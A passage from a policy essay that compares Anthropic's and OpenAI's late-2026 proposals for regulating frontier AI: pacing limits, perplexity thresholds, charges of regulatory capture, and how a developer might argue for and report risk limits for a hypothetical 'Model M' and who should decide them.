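Both companies published proposals on 30 November that would put more of these decisions under common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and "pacing the frontier".

The last of these would let the government block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to accept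 the full delay while its competitors accept none, but its choice of a shorter wait shouldn't count as evidence that 14 days is enough.

Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. The requirements for the first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor a model.

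| Dispute | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | The government blocks unacceptable risks | Limits on AI's lead over people, adjusted over time |
| What to measure | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards have kept up | Perplexity, with other evaluations |
| How much evidence is enough | Risk assessments, compulsory tests and embedded evaluators | Proof of sufficient safeguards before each threshold |
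| Who decides | The government, under a law | Society should set the limits, but enforcement is left open |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it a probability of one in two would have a perplexity of 2. It has the advantage of changing fairly smoothly as models improve, whereas a model can go from failing a hard test to passing it with little warning.

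Two models with equal perplexity can be very different in practice if one reasons at length before answering or has better tools. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, according to a TechCrunch report cited by InfoCom. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If a regulator set a threshold in perplexity alone, a developer could comply with it and still make the model more dangerous in some other way. The regulator would therefore have to rely heavily on other evaluations.

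The proposals also leave the hardest numbers unspecified. Anthropic had offered some in October, in a confidential draft bill obtained by Politico. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics said this let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

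Any threshold for government intervention leaves some harm below it, even if nobody writes the threshold down. California's law already uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic didn't invent them. The critics' objection to who was proposing the threshold is stronger. The figures also specify only how severe the harm must be, not how likely, so a regulator still wouldn't know whether to block a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 60 people.

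### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, he said that testing models before release would create a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). Large companies can survive long delays before release more easily than small ones.

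Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the outside evaluators would come from a network tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. The allegation assumes that the government would license evaluators with those ties, which a law could forbid.

In September, Conrad Stosz, who once led the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), said that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from CAISI and wanted to choose their own evaluators and auditing terms (Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026)). Stosz now works at Transluce, which evaluates models for these companies, so he isn't neutral either. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this concern, because the government would do the testing or license the testers.

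Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers without a stake in these companies share their fears. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect.

This is good evidence that the fears are sincere. It is weaker evidence about capture, because someone can sincerely believe in a danger and still propose the remedy that best suits their company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and asks why the industry should police itself.

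Examining whom a proposal would burden is more useful than guessing at motives. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed revenue and spending thresholds intended to cover very large developers. The rules would therefore do little to hinder a three-person start-up, but they could still protect Anthropic from a well-funded newcomer that had reached the frontier without a compliance department. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and thinks obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

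Others think Amodei's plan would do too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and some safety experts say the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

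Even a perfect safety case for Model M might not change Sacks's or Casar's position, because Sacks objects to government approval of models before release and Casar objects to letting companies build some systems at all. Congress may have to choose between such views. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders have called for legislation.

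### Arguing for the limit itself

While Congress argues, Model M's developer still has to write something. It can start by treating the standard as a claim with its own support. The text might read as follows (the details are invented):

> We claim that a yearly cyber risk below 0.0004 is acceptable for the public release of Model M. We chose this limit in March, before testing began. If ten developers each imposed this much risk, the chance of at least one severe cyber incident would be about 0.4% a year. We think that risk is worth accepting because Model M helps hospitals and small businesses find flaws in their own software. Most of the people who would bear the risk are not our customers, and we have not asked them. We would lower the limit if more than ten developers released comparable models.

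A reviewer can now accept the risk estimate but reject the limit, and say exactly where the argument for the limit fails. One reason to require the sentence about people who aren't customers is that it is uncomfortable to write. The date the limit was set also matters, because a developer that picks its limit after seeing the results can always find a respectable argument for a number slightly above them.

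This doesn't settle the dispute, because the developer is still arguing that it should be allowed to proceed, but it does stop the limit from being accepted as a definition without question.

### Reporting rival results and dissents

The developer should also report how Model M does under standards the developer didn't choose. It can publish the risk limits at which the verdict changes, so that readers can check the model against their own limit. Model M passes any limit on total risk above 0.0002 if people judge by the median, above about 0.00055 if they judge by the average, and above 0.002 if they judge by the top of the range.

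Counting the tests a model passes would be a mistake, because the developer could raise the count by adding easier tests. Model M passes two of the five tests in the table and would pass three of six if the developer added an easier one. Critics should therefore be able to nominate some of the tests.

The added-risk result also needs a warning, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If public models accounted for 0.00014 of the risk instead of 0.00018, Model M would add 0.00006 and fail. The developer should name the public models in the comparison and say whether any are its own, since it could otherwise use the risk from its earlier releases to justify a new one.

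Published dissents also help by showing the public and the developer what the objections are. OpenAI's guidelines already require a dissent report before a training run, but the public doesn't see it. In Sweden, people could read the regulator's opinion and the court's, and SKB knew which five doubts it had to address. A dissent about Model M would be most useful if it identified the kind of disagreement: "I accept the estimate of 0.0002. I would not release the model, because there is a 31% chance that we are over our own limit." The chief executive couldn't answer that objection with another summary of the test results.

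Employees may write cautious dissents if they expect them to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and a developer may publish a dissent and then ignore it. The developer should at least have to say whether it disputes the facts or accepts them but prefers a different standard.

### Naming the body that decides

None of this settles whether the figure should be 0.0004 or 0.0001. Someone has to choose, and it shouldn't be the company that will profit from the higher figure. Anthropic accepts a version of this. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that officials need the power to stop or discourage the release of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe, but that this power shouldn't be too broad.

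Any body named to do this work must also be able to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether the agency had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The institute suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

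The evaluations that the agency hasn't finished by the deadline probably won't be a random sample, because complicated cases take longest and a developer with something to hide can answer questions slowly. If the default is release, the models that most need checking are the most likely to escape it. If the default is refusal, an underfunded agency can stop the whole industry without explaining why, which is close to Hyperdimensional's complaint. A short automatic extension, followed by a decision that someone has to sign, seems better than either.

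The decision-maker can still choose badly. The Yucca Mountain decision involved a statute, an expert academy, two agencies and a court, and the site still has no repository. But the people involved could at least find out which rule had failed and who could change it, which users of Fable 5 could not do.

Suppose a regulator rules that Model M's average risk must be below 0.0004. Model M's average is 0.00055, so it fails. Most of that average comes from the upper end of the range, so the developer works on that end by limiting the most dangerous cyber features to vetted customers. If this lowers the top of the range from 0.002 to 0.0008 and changes nothing else, the average falls to about 0.00029 and Model M passes. It would still fail if the regulator applied the limit to the top of the range, and anyone who prefers that test can see this from the published figures.
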